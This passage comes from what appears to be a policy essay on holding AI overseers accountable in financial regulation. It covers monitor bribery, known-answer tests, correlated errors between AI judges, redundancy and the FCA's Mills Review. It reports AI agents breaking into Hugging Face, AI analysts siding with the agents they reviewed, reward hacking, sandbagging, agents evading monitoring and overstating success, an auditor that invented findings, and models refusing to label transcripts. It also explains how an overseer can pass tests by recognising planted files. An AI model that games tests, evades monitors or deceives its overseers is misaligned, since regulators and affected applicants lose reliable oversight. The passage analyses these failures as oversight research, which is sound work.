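The fear of dismissal can replace some or all of the reward. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) models a monitor who earns a wage *w* and loses it if the principal discovers a false report, which happens with probability *q*. In the simplest case, the monitor accepts any bribe larger than *qw*. If the principal discovers 10% of false reports, the wage must be at least 500,000 for the monitor to refuse a bribe of 50,000. If better audits raise the rate to 50%, a wage of 100,000 is enough.

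Ortner and Chassang show that varying the monitor's wage at random and keeping it secret from the agent can also help. A bank that does not know the wage does not know how large a bribe to offer, and if it offers too little, the monitor may report honestly. In a simple example, random wages save more than 50% compared with a fixed wage under plausible assumptions. But if monitors already differ in how reluctant they are to take bribes, and banks cannot see this, random wages can make matters worse.

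A firm will pay to suppress bad news about itself but has no reason to suppress good news. So in the lending example, bribery by banks would add to the 200 misses but not change the 49,950 false alarms. Sampling flagged decisions would not reveal the bribery, because misses are not flagged.

Banks can also use threats. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, consider an agent that can retaliate against whoever reports it. If the principal investigates only after receiving a report, the agent can infer from any investigation that somebody reported it. They conclude that the principal must sometimes investigate agents nobody has complained about, so that a whistleblower can plausibly deny being the source. They also warn that a lack of complaints may mean either that there is little corruption or that potential witnesses are afraid.

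Random inspections of unflagged loans would give cover to a bank employee or a vendor's engineer who wanted to report a problem.

Tirole adds that secret deals are easier to enforce between people who deal with each other for a long time. He thinks this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and why governments move civil servants between posts. The same reasoning supports rotating the regulator's staff who set the overseer's threshold, although new staff will know less about the system, which increases the vendor's information advantage.

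### Delegating to an ally

A principal has less to fear from an agent's hidden information if the agent shares its aims. Such an agent has little to gain by misleading the principal about what it knows, and can use its discretion in ways the principal would approve of. Political scientists call the idea that a principal should delegate more to agents who share its aims, other things being equal, the *ally principle*.

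Agents often differ in expertise as well as priorities. One who shares the regulator's priorities but knows little about credit models may make worse decisions than an expert whose priorities are slightly different. If the regulator wants to flag loans above a certain level of risk, an expert who consistently sets the threshold a little too high may serve it better than a like-minded amateur who sets it sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low.

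A principal may also want an agent whose aims differ from its own, to guard against future temptation. A government that expects to be tempted to cut interest rates before an election may hand control of them to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Similarly, a regulator that expects pressure to go easy on a large bank might choose an overseer that applies the law more strictly than its own staff would, and make that strictness hard to change.

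It is also hard to know whether an agent shares your goals. The Academy's paper describes work by Tirole and Eric Maskin on officials who may care about the public good or only about themselves. Public-spirited officials should have plenty of freedom and selfish ones little, but the public cannot be sure which kind it has. In their model, voters leave decisions to officials with limited terms when the issues need expertise and the results show fairly quickly. When decisions take longer to evaluate, replacing officials at elections is less useful. The overseer's misses may never come to light, so they belong with the decisions that are hard to evaluate.

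A vendor whose interests match the regulator's may still not serve the public. Both may prefer a low count of misses, since a high one embarrasses them both, so Parliament would be unwise to take their agreement as reassurance. Legislatures often rely more on the procedures they impose on agencies than on finding allies.

An AI overseer makes the principle harder to apply, because the regulator cannot interview a model about its loyalties and rely on the answers. The regulator can check how often the model's verdicts match its own experts' verdicts on the same files. It can also check the vendor's other business, because a vendor that sells lending models to the banks has a reason to keep them happy, even if its overseer agreed closely with the experts last year.

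### What changes when the monitor is software

Robinson rests because watching is tiring. Software does not get tired or earn a wage, so a bonus would not motivate it. The vendor bears the effort cost in Rahman's condition because it pays for the computing and the engineers, so any bonus has to go to the vendor.

Suppose reading a file properly costs the vendor 0.15 more than passing it after a token glance. On 1,000,000 files a month, the vendor could save 150,000 by passing everything. The audit office plants 1,000 invented files, half of them unlawful, and arranges for the regulator to pay a bonus for each correct answer. A properly run overseer gets 875 right (400 of the unlawful files and 475 of the lawful ones), while one that passes everything gets 500 right. For proper reading to be worthwhile, the bonuses for the 375 additional correct answers must total more than the 150,000 saved,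 so each bonus must exceed 400.

That would cost the regulator about 350,000 a month. It could instead pay a fixed fee and deduct 400 for each wrong answer, which gives the vendor the same incentive. A vendor that ran the overseer properly would lose 50,000 a month, and one whose overseer passed everything would lose 200,000. Public contracts could include such a term without any new theory of accountability, provided that the deductions are large enough and someone other than the vendor writes the tests.

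The bonus does not fix the regulator's incentives. Its staff look better if the overseer scores well, so they have a reason to plant easy cases. In Rahman's model, the secret instructions must not come from Robinson or Friday, because either could use that power to escape scrutiny. Likewise, neither the vendor nor the regulator should write the tests that parliament uses to judge them. The audit office is a better choice, though it may need to hire people who understand lending.

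A regulator can test an automated overseer more extensively than a human inspector because software is easy to copy. An inspector can take only a limited number of tests, and may be sharper on the day of the test than a week later. The regulator can give a copy of the overseer thousands of test files in an afternoon and repeat the tests after every update.

Testing with planted cases also takes far fewer files than random sampling. About 250 planted violations would be enough to estimate the miss rate to within a quarter of its value, with 95% confidence, whereas random sampling would require staff to read more than 200,000 unflagged files. The estimate holds only for the mix of violations that the tester planted.

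Measuring performance directly on a copy can leave the regulator with little need for bonuses or secrecy, but only if the copy matches the software used on the real files. The vendor could submit a large, careful model for testing and run a cheaper one on the real files. The regulator can prevent this by running the software on its own computers and checking that the version has not changed. If the vendor runs it, the regulator has to mix some unannounced tests in with the real files.

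Automating oversight can both reduce and increase the risk of bribery. An AI overseer has no use for money, and it can replace many inspectors whom banks might have bribed one at a time. However, a single engineer or official who can change its settings may control the verdict on every file. If a bank makes 50 unlawful decisions a month and would pay 50,000 to hide each one, it could be willing to pay that person up to 2.5 million a month. Applying Tirole's condition to each file separately would therefore badly understate the temptation.

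The obvious defence is to make tampering easy to discover. If the system records every settings change and two people must approve each one, the chance of getting caught rises and the bank has to bribe more people. These measures help prevent corrupt deals, but not blind spots that two AI overseers happen to share.

The most serious difficulty arises if the overseer can tell planted files from real ones, because known-answer tests are informative only if it treats both the same way. Suppose it recognises 60% of the planted violations and catches all of those, but catches only half of the other violations, planted or real. Its test score will be 80%, the same as in the lending example, but it will miss 500 of the 1,000 unlawful decisions each month instead of the 200 the score implies. Planting more files of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

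This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, since invented loan files may be tidier than real ones and therefore easier to judge. It can also happen because the vendor has learned what the test files look like and tuned the system to them. Basing the planted files on real ones makes them harder to recognise, but a high score does not by itself prove that the overseer failed to recognise them. To find out, the audit office needs evidence from real decisions, where it did not write the answers, such as successful complaints by applicants or the 14,000 unflagged files that its staff could read once a year.

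## Whether one AI can reliably check another

An audit office that tests an AI overseer should check both how often the overseer errs and whether it errs on the same cases as the system it oversees. In the lending example, the overseer misses 20% of the unlawful decisions. Suppose one bank makes 200 of the 1,000 unlawful decisions, and its lending model comes from the same developer as the overseer. If the overseer missed all 200 and caught the other 800, its miss rate would still be 20%, but that bank would in effect have no supervision.

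### An inquiry that depended on AI analysts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let in two outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and explains at some length why they were not sure of it. METR is not a public body, but a public inquiry into a similar incident would have just as many records to review.

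The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, put the total at roughly 10,000 novels. The investigators couldn't read all of this themselves, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, look for patterns and pick out passages for them to read. This used about $400,000 of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. That was also too much to check in full, so the investigators spot-checked what they could and said they had to defer substantially to the AI analysts.

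One of METR's three reasons for treating this as a limitation is that the AI analysts probably made errors nobody caught. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An automated search for one kind of misconduct turned up 96 instances but missed several that the investigators found.

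The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an analyst's summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. A second analyst, which was supposed to check the first, made the error worse by suggesting that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents in the scheme had approved the conduct. Albergotti compared this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had agreed to the job.

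Finally, the investigators had no defence against an analyst that set out to deceive them. They did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They had particular reason to worry because GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents they were studying.

OpenAI also set many of the inquiry's terms. It chose the dates in scope, supplied the data and the credits, and could redact non-public information from the report. The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and shared a much broader set when they pointed out the gaps. METR took no payment, and states that anything OpenAI removed that was important to its conclusions is noted in the report. It also states that it was aware a harsh report might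 discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its judgment calls in drafting. A statutory auditor with a legal right of access would be in a stronger position.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but says that people could not have done the work in the time available. The investigators' findings seem to have been more reliable where they could ask a narrow question and test the answer. For example, they checked how complete their records were by trying to trace each of 100 randomly chosen messages to a transcript. They estimated that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. They could not run a similar test on questions about what an agent intended.

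### How often AI auditors catch misbehaviour

The METR investigation shows how AI analysts can fail but not how often they do. Measuring that requires transcripts whose correct labels are known. METR (2025) had published such a collection, MALT, with 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found misbehaviour in 1,676. Much of it was *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, or *sandbagging*, in which it deliberately does worse than it can. When METR tested AI monitors on the reviewed transcripts, the best ones caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of the benign runs.

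A year later, doubts raised in the report on the Hugging Face incident prompted the political scientists Hall and Thompson to rerun the tests in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). They used two of the models METR had tested, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With false alarms again at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two further models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have changed this, but kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A regulator whose overseer declined some files would need to count them separately rather than treat them as lawful.

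The sandbagging result is limited evidence that a monitor would catch real sandbagging. METR found no natural cases of sabotage, so it instructed a model to underperform and then edited the instructions out of the model's written reasoning. METR warns that the resulting cases are often obvious, and that some sandbagging may leave no trace in a transcript. It says a high score on MALT is not enough to show that a monitor would detect real risks. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which testers could not reliably distinguish models that hid their abilities from models that did not.

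AI checkers' miss rates can fall quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI systems find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July one found 99%. That top score is for papers with a single error of a type the researchers had already classified, so it is weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of error. Still, performance changes fast enough that an audit office should not rely on last year's measurement of an overseer, whether the result was good or bad.

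### Why most flags can be wrong

The effect of a 5% false-alarm rate on a regulator's workload depends on how common violations are. Suppose an auditor caught 80% of the misbehaviour in METR's hand-reviewed transcripts and flagged 5% of the benign runs. It would raise about 1,340 correct flags and 51 false ones, so 96% of its flags would be right. The overseer in the lending example has the same error rates, but violations there are much rarer, so only 800 of its 50,750 flags, or 1.6%, are right.

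Let *b* be the share of decisions that are unlawful (the *base rate*), *c* the share of unlawful decisions that the overseer catches, and *f* the share of lawful decisions that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

*cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *c* at 80% and *f* at 5%, a million decisions would give these results:

| Share of decisions that are unlawful | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
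|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the lending example) | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 2% | 16,000 | 49,000 | 25% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |

A base rate of 2% is realistic for some AI agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. Around 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and around 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. METR's collection can't be used to estimate a base rate, because METR's researchers searched for bad behaviour and also induced it.

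Catching more violations barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If the overseer in the lending example caught 99% of unlawful decisions and still flagged 5% of the lawful ones, about 990 of its 50,940 flags would be correct, or 1.9%. For half its flags to be correct at the original catch rate of 80%, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%. A vendor that advertises only its product's catch rate therefore omits the false-alarm rate, which matters most to the people who must read the flags.

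How a developer trains an overseer can also increase false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an AI auditor to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. Under simple scoring rules, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. The same problem arises when a human monitor is paid only for finding fault. Comparing pairs of investigations gave better results, but the researchers also had to include models with nothing to hide, which made up half the training cases in their best version.

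### Catching every case or estimating how many there are

Hall and Thompson conclude that using the auditors they tested to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour isn't feasible, because trying to catch more instances produces more and more false alarms. They think the same auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is.

The lending example supports the first conclusion. If staff spent half an hour on each of the 50,750 flags, they would need about 25,000 hours a month, the work of roughly 170 people. They would find 800 unlawful decisions and miss the other 200. The regulator could lower the threshold to catch more. If this raised the catch rate to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 20%, the overseer would find 150 more violations and raise about 150,000 more false alarms, so staff would have to review around 1,000 more files for each additional violation.

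Estimating how many violations there are does not require anyone to identify them all. If the overseer flags a share *F* of all decisions, then

*b* = (*F* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

In the lending example, *F* is 5.075%, so the formula gives 0.075% divided by 75%, or 0.1%, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the regulator believed that rate was 4.9% instead of 5%, it would estimate that 0.23% of decisions were unlawful, more than double the true figure. If it believed the rate was 5.1%, it would get a negative number. With a true base rate of 2%, the same two errors would only move the estimate to 2.1% or 1.9%. So the second conclusion holds for fairly common misbehaviour, but the regulator cannot measure something as rare as the unlawful loans from flag counts alone.

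People can correct the estimate by reading a random sample of the flagged files and making the final judgment on each. About 3,800 files would be enough to estimate the number of correct flags to within 25%, with 95% confidence. The regulator would then divide that number by the catch rate to estimate total violations. It could get the catch rate from known-answer tests if the planted violations resembled the real ones. Without the overseer, staff would have to read about 61,000 randomly chosen decisions to estimate total violations as precisely.

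### What a second overseer adds

A natural response to 200 misses is to buy a second overseer. Suppose it also misses 20% of unlawful decisions. If its misses are independent of the first overseer's, it will miss 40 of those 200. But the same files may be difficult for both, which would lead to *correlated errors*, and more than 40 unlawful decisions would then get past both overseers.

The correlation *r* measures how strongly the misses go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both overseers always miss the same cases. If each misses a share *p* of the violations, the share that both miss is

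*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

The term *p*² is the share of violations both overseers would miss if their errors were independent, and the rest is what shared errors add. With *p* at 20%, two independent overseers both miss 4% of the violations, or 40 of the 1,000. If *r* is 0.5, they both miss 4% + 0.5 × 16% = 12%, or 120. The second overseer then catches 80 of the 200 violations that the existing one missed, instead of 160.

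Correlation also makes agreement between the overseers weaker evidence. Suppose the regulator tries to reduce false alarms by investigating only decisions that both overseers flag. Suppose also that the same *r* applies to their false alarms.

| | Independent (*r* = 0) | Correlated (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful decisions that both miss | 40 | 120 |
| Unlawful decisions that both flag | 640 | 720 |
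| Lawful decisions that both flag | about 2,500 | about 26,200 |
| Share of double flags that are right | 20% | 2.7% |

A double flag is right about 20% of the time if the two systems' errors are independent, a big improvement on 1.6%, but only about 2.7% of the time if the errors are correlated. A bank contesting a double flag could fairly ask how often the two systems are wrong together, and the regulator could not answer from the flags alone.

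### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Research on correlated errors has grown quickly since 2025. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

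Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers adjusted for company and architecture, so buying models from different companies may not make their errors independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable. They used a different measure, which adjusts for the agreement that two accurate models would reach by chance.

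These results do not give a value of *r* for an overseer. Two models that both answer a four-option question wrongly may choose different answers, but an overseer's verdict is usually yes or no, and two wrong yes-or-no verdicts on the same file always match. Later studies directly measured whether two models are wrong on the same files, which is what matters for an overseer.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of short texts relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while nine independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

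Statisticians express such a loss as an *effective number* of judges. For *k* judges with an average correlation *r*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Nine judges with a correlation of *r* = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise that number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. On this set, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Established methods of weighting the votes made little difference.

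People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators rejected. Human judges were more independent than the models, but still far from fully independent. Across the three sets, Kohli's effective number was 4.0 to 5.8 for the humans and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, were right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs about safety, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Ten judges built on smaller models that anyone can download were much less accurate, at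 63%, but their errors correlated at only about 0.2 on average.

Ignoring the correlation between judges can change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues compared preferred with rejected responses in groups of 100 pairs, using ten judges' votes on each pair. For one type of question, the result in 28% of the groups was statistically significant when they counted all 1,000 votes as separate evidence, but not when they counted each pair once. A regulator would make the same mistake if it had five overseers check the same bank files and reported five times as much evidence.

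Some studies probably overstate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But an unexpected event surprises every forecaster. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had learned anything from the other. The study suggests plausible reasons for real convergence, such as overlapping training data and similar training methods, but its correlations don't separate that convergence from the surprise any forecaster would share. For the lending example, an *r* of about 0.5 between two leading models seems a reasonable assumption, though a study of another task can't establish it.

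### Judges that favour similar models

Errors shared between models matter most when one model oversees the other. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers, instead of an answer key, to grade other models. The grader gave credit for any wrong answer that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those made by the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked down correct answers to questions it got wrong.

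A lending model might wrongly treat a career break as a sign of unreliability and refuse a loan. An overseer that learned the same association from similar text may find the refusal reasonable, even if it has no bias in favor of the lending model.

Goel and colleagues tested for this kind of favouritism with nine judges and 39 models. Each model answered thousands of hard questions twice, once by choosing from a list and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges marked the free answers without seeing a key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model as right 67% of the time, though the small Qwen model's multiple-choice accuracy was 41% and the Llama model's was 51%. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar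 to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Not all AI judges favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled statistically for response quality and found this bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. The control is important because a good model may rate its relatives highly simply because they are good, a difficulty that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also stresses. An audit office should therefore test the particular combination of overseer and overseen system rather than rely on a general reputation for bias or fairness.

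A model can also judge its own earlier actions more leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate how risky or correct an action was. The same action appeared either as material a user had supplied in a new conversation or as something the model had just done in the current one. Models often rated it as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve unsafe code. Merely telling the model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias came from the layout of the conversation. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably reduce it.

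The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and often weak or absent when the action came from elsewhere. A test that uses fixed examples can therefore overstate how well a system monitors itself in practice. A regulator that relies on a bank's own compliance AI should discount its review of a lending decision if the same model made that decision earlier in the session. Having a separate copy of the model read the file from scratch would remove much of this bias, but the copy would still have all the blind spots it got from training.

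### The arguments for and against redundancy

Engineers have long added backup parts to machines, and the political scientist Martin Landau argued that governments should have backups too. His paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) criticised reformers who treated any overlap between agencies as waste. An organisation with no overlap fails as soon as one part does. With backups, if each part fails once in 100 times, two independent parts fail together once in 10,000 times and three once in a million. Reliable organisations can therefore be built from unreliable parts, and Landau saw the US Constitution, with its two legislative chambers and separate courts, as a design of this kind.

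The argument suits AI overseers in one respect, because a second AI overseer costs much less than a second agency. But as Landau recognised, multiplying the failure rates works only if the parts fail independently. If three overseers each miss 20% of violations and fail independently, all three would miss 8 of the 1,000 unlawful loans. Because leading models' errors are correlated, a regulator should expect far more to be missed.

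Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear weapons safety, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding backups can make a system less safe. He was writing about proposals to post more guards at nuclear facilities, and gave three reasons. The first is *common-mode error*, where a single cause defeats several safeguards at once or an added part itself creates a danger, such as a new guard who turns out to be a thief. The second is *social shirking*, where people do less because they assume someone else will deal with the problem. The third is *overcompensation*, where people take more risks because they feel protected.

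The formula for joint misses accounts for correlated blind spots, which are common-mode errors. Social shirking and overcompensation come from the people around the software. Staff may read a flag less carefully if a second overseer will review the file anyway, and each vendor may expect the other's product to catch what its own misses.

Overcompensation can cancel the benefit of a second overseer. Suppose the regulator buys one and, feeling safer, raises both overseers' thresholds to reduce false alarms, so that each now misses 35% of violations. If it assumes their misses are independent, it will expect the two to miss about 120 of the 1,000 together, down from the 200 that one overseer missed at the old threshold. If *r* is 0.5, they will miss about 236, and the regulator will protect fewer applicants with two overseers than it did with one.

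Landau and Sagan disagree less than they seem to. If nothing else changes, a second overseer that catches any new violations reduces the number missed, even if *r* is high. Sagan argues that other things usually do change. A regulator could guard against this by keeping the original threshold and staffing until it has measured how many additional violations the second overseer finds.

### What diversity can buy

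Buying from a different vendor does little to make models' errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, close to the 0.40 between models from Google. Superficial changes helped even less. Rewording the instructions did not make the smaller models' errors noticeably more independent, and a second copy of one model, trained from a different random starting point, added only about a tenth of an effective judge. Using a different vendor may still have other benefits, such as making it harder for a bank to bribe everyone involved.

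Mixing strong and weak models worked better. The errors of a leading model and a smaller downloadable one had a correlation of only 0.07. Suppose a regulator's existing overseer misses 20% of violations and can be paired with either of two others. The first also misses 20%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the existing overseer's. The second misses 35%, with a correlation of 0.07. Out of 1,000 violations, the existing overseer and the first would both miss about 130, while the existing overseer and the second would both miss about 83. The weaker overseer would therefore be the better backup, though it would probably also raise more false alarms. It should not have an equal vote, however. Hossain and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, a panel of the three leading models from different companies scored 93.3%, while a panel that mixed strong and weak models scored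 91.5%.

An overseer with different data can find violations that the bank's own files don't show. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 unlawful decisions look lawful on file because the bank recorded a false reason for the refusal. Each overseer misses all of these and another 100 of the remaining 900. Even if their other misses are independent, two overseers will both miss about 111, and adding more overseers who read the same files cannot reduce that number below 100. An overseer that could compare the bank's stated reasons with applicants' tax or payment records might find some of the 100, even if it were less capable in every other way.

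Different methods help for a similar reason, since a language model's misreading of a file would not affect a check that doesn't rely on one. A simple program could resubmit each application to the bank's lending model with only the applicant's age changed, and record whether the decision changed too. The program would not interpret the file, so a plausible excuse for the refusal could not mislead it. A statistical comparison of refusals across groups, like the one the CFPB's examiners made, can find discrimination that no single file would reveal. However, the program would miss discrimination by a bank that used some other detail as a stand-in for age, and the comparison could not show whether an individual applicant's refusal was unlawful.

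A regulator cannot learn from any of this how independent its own overseers are. It also cannot judge by whether they agree, since two accurate systems would agree and so would two with the same blind spot. It needs to test them on cases with known answers. Measuring one overseer's miss rate reasonably well takes about 250 planted violations, and the same number would give a useful indication of *r*. Two overseers that each miss 20% would both miss about 10 of the 250 if their errors were independent, and about 30 if *r* were 0.5. Because planted cases have the limits already described, the audit office should also run both overseers on unlawful decisions revealed by applicants' complaints.

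## Whether human approval makes someone answerable

Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation* summarises the FCA's 2026/27 work programme, which promises to keep human decision-making at the core of regulatory action while using generative AI to review documents. In the lending example, such a promise would mean that no bank faces action over a flagged loan until a member of staff has approved the flag. A court or a parliament could then question that person, but they could explain very little if they had no real chance to refuse.

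### Nominal and effective approval

Approval is *nominal* if a person signs and the action cannot go ahead without the signature. It is *effective* if that person also has the time to examine the case, the knowledge to judge it, the authority to withhold approval, and no strong reason to avoid doing so. A trainee may have enough time but be unable to recognize an unlawful refusal. An expert may have a manager who overrules them whenever they withhold approval, or a bonus that depends on the number of files cleared.

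Nominal and effective approval leave the same record, a name and a date beside a decision, so a forum cannot tell from the record which one took place. It can find out by giving the approver a wrong recommendation and checking whether they sign it, because someone who signs right and wrong recommendations alike has no influence on the outcome.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) judges human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It describes three increasingly demanding forms of oversight. In *handover*, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In *error detection*, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, the person corrects the AI when it is wrong and trusts it when it is right, so that the two together do better than either alone. A regulator that asks staff to approve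 an AI overseer's flags needs at least error detection. Handover would not be enough, because an overseer that wrongly flags a loan usually gives no sign that it has failed.

### Where the Mills Review draws the line

The Mills Review, led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills, contains the most detailed plan for human approval in AI-assisted financial supervision. Its report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), describes a spectrum of autonomy with five roles, each named after what the human does. Recommendation 6 applies the spectrum to the FCA's own work.

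| Human role | How the work is divided | What the FCA's agents might do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | Search, summarise, draft and check information |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI plan and act together | The same, with staff still fully in control |
| Consultant | The AI leads and the person gives guidance | Monitor risk indicators, link evidence across firms and propose enquiries |
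| Approver | The AI prepares or starts actions and the person authorises key steps | Prepare information requests, findings and supervisory actions for sign-off |
| Observer | The AI acts within preset limits and the person monitors the results | Excluded |

The Consultant role is ambiguous. In the executive summary, the human decides at this level, but in a later diagram the AI leads and the human only gives guidance. An official called before a committee would want to know which applied.

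Recommendation 6 calls for an Agentic Supervisory Model, which the FCA would build in phases through five sets of actions. The FCA would first introduce tools that help staff authorise and supervise firms, and automate routine, lower-risk processes. It would then prepare for agents that triage what firms submit, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations, draft follow-up requests and exchange information with the firms' own agents. A third set of tools would monitor the whole market in near real time. If many lenders relied on one model and an update changed its behaviour, each lender might notice only a small shift, but the FCA could see the pattern. The other two sets of actions are to reorganise the FCA so that findings lead to faster intervention, and to train staff and update its governance.

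Mills would let the FCA develop AI to the Consultant and Approver levels but not the Observer level. Human supervisors would remain responsible for key decisions, including exercising judgement, overseeing the AI and dealing with firms, except where agents communicate with agents. People would also decide when to intervene and when to take enforcement action.

This limit applies to what the agents propose to do and does much less about what they leave alone. Even at the Approver level, the agents would monitor continuously and escalate exceptions to staff, so the software would largely determine which cases staff see. In the lending example, staff sign off only on the 50,750 flags. They are observers at best for the 949,250 decisions that the overseer passes, which include all 200 misses. A regulator could therefore respect the limit and still let the software make the decisions that matter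 most to applicants whom banks have unlawfully refused.

### Who would check the FCA's agents

Mills wants the FCA's own use of AI to meet the standards it expects of firms. Elsewhere, the Review says firms should keep testing their systems after deployment and have controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected bounds. The FCA checks whether firms do this. Recommendation 6 calls for audit and escalation protocols for the supervisory agents, but it names no outside body to check them and proposes no maximum miss rate. It addresses false alarms by asking the FCA to consider its tolerances and thresholds, so that closer monitoring does not discourage innovation or reasonable risk-taking.

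Another recommendation is that the FCA's AI Lab assess the models used in finance, so that the regulator does not have to rely on what firms and developers say about them. The Lab could presumably assess the FCA's own agents too, but it would be judging its colleagues' work.

As far as the available record shows, the FCA's board has not yet said publicly whether it accepts recommendation 6. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists all seven recommendations as matters for the board to consider. When the Review came out in July, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, said the recommendations built on existing work, including the FCA's "own use of AI to be a smarter regulator", according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase of AI-driven change*.

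The FCA has nevertheless moved in the direction that Mills proposed. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reported that the FCA said in October it planned to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and intervenes faster. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, described tools for supervising the transaction reports of about 9,000 smaller wholesale firms. A head of agentic AI would add another internal check. EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (2026) reported that the FCA was recruiting for the role, whose duties include model governance.

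In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Under this approach, firms and their senior managers remain responsible for meeting regulatory obligations, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported. The equivalent question for the FCA is which of its senior people answers for its AI agents, and to whom.

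### Ten approvers and 50,750 flags

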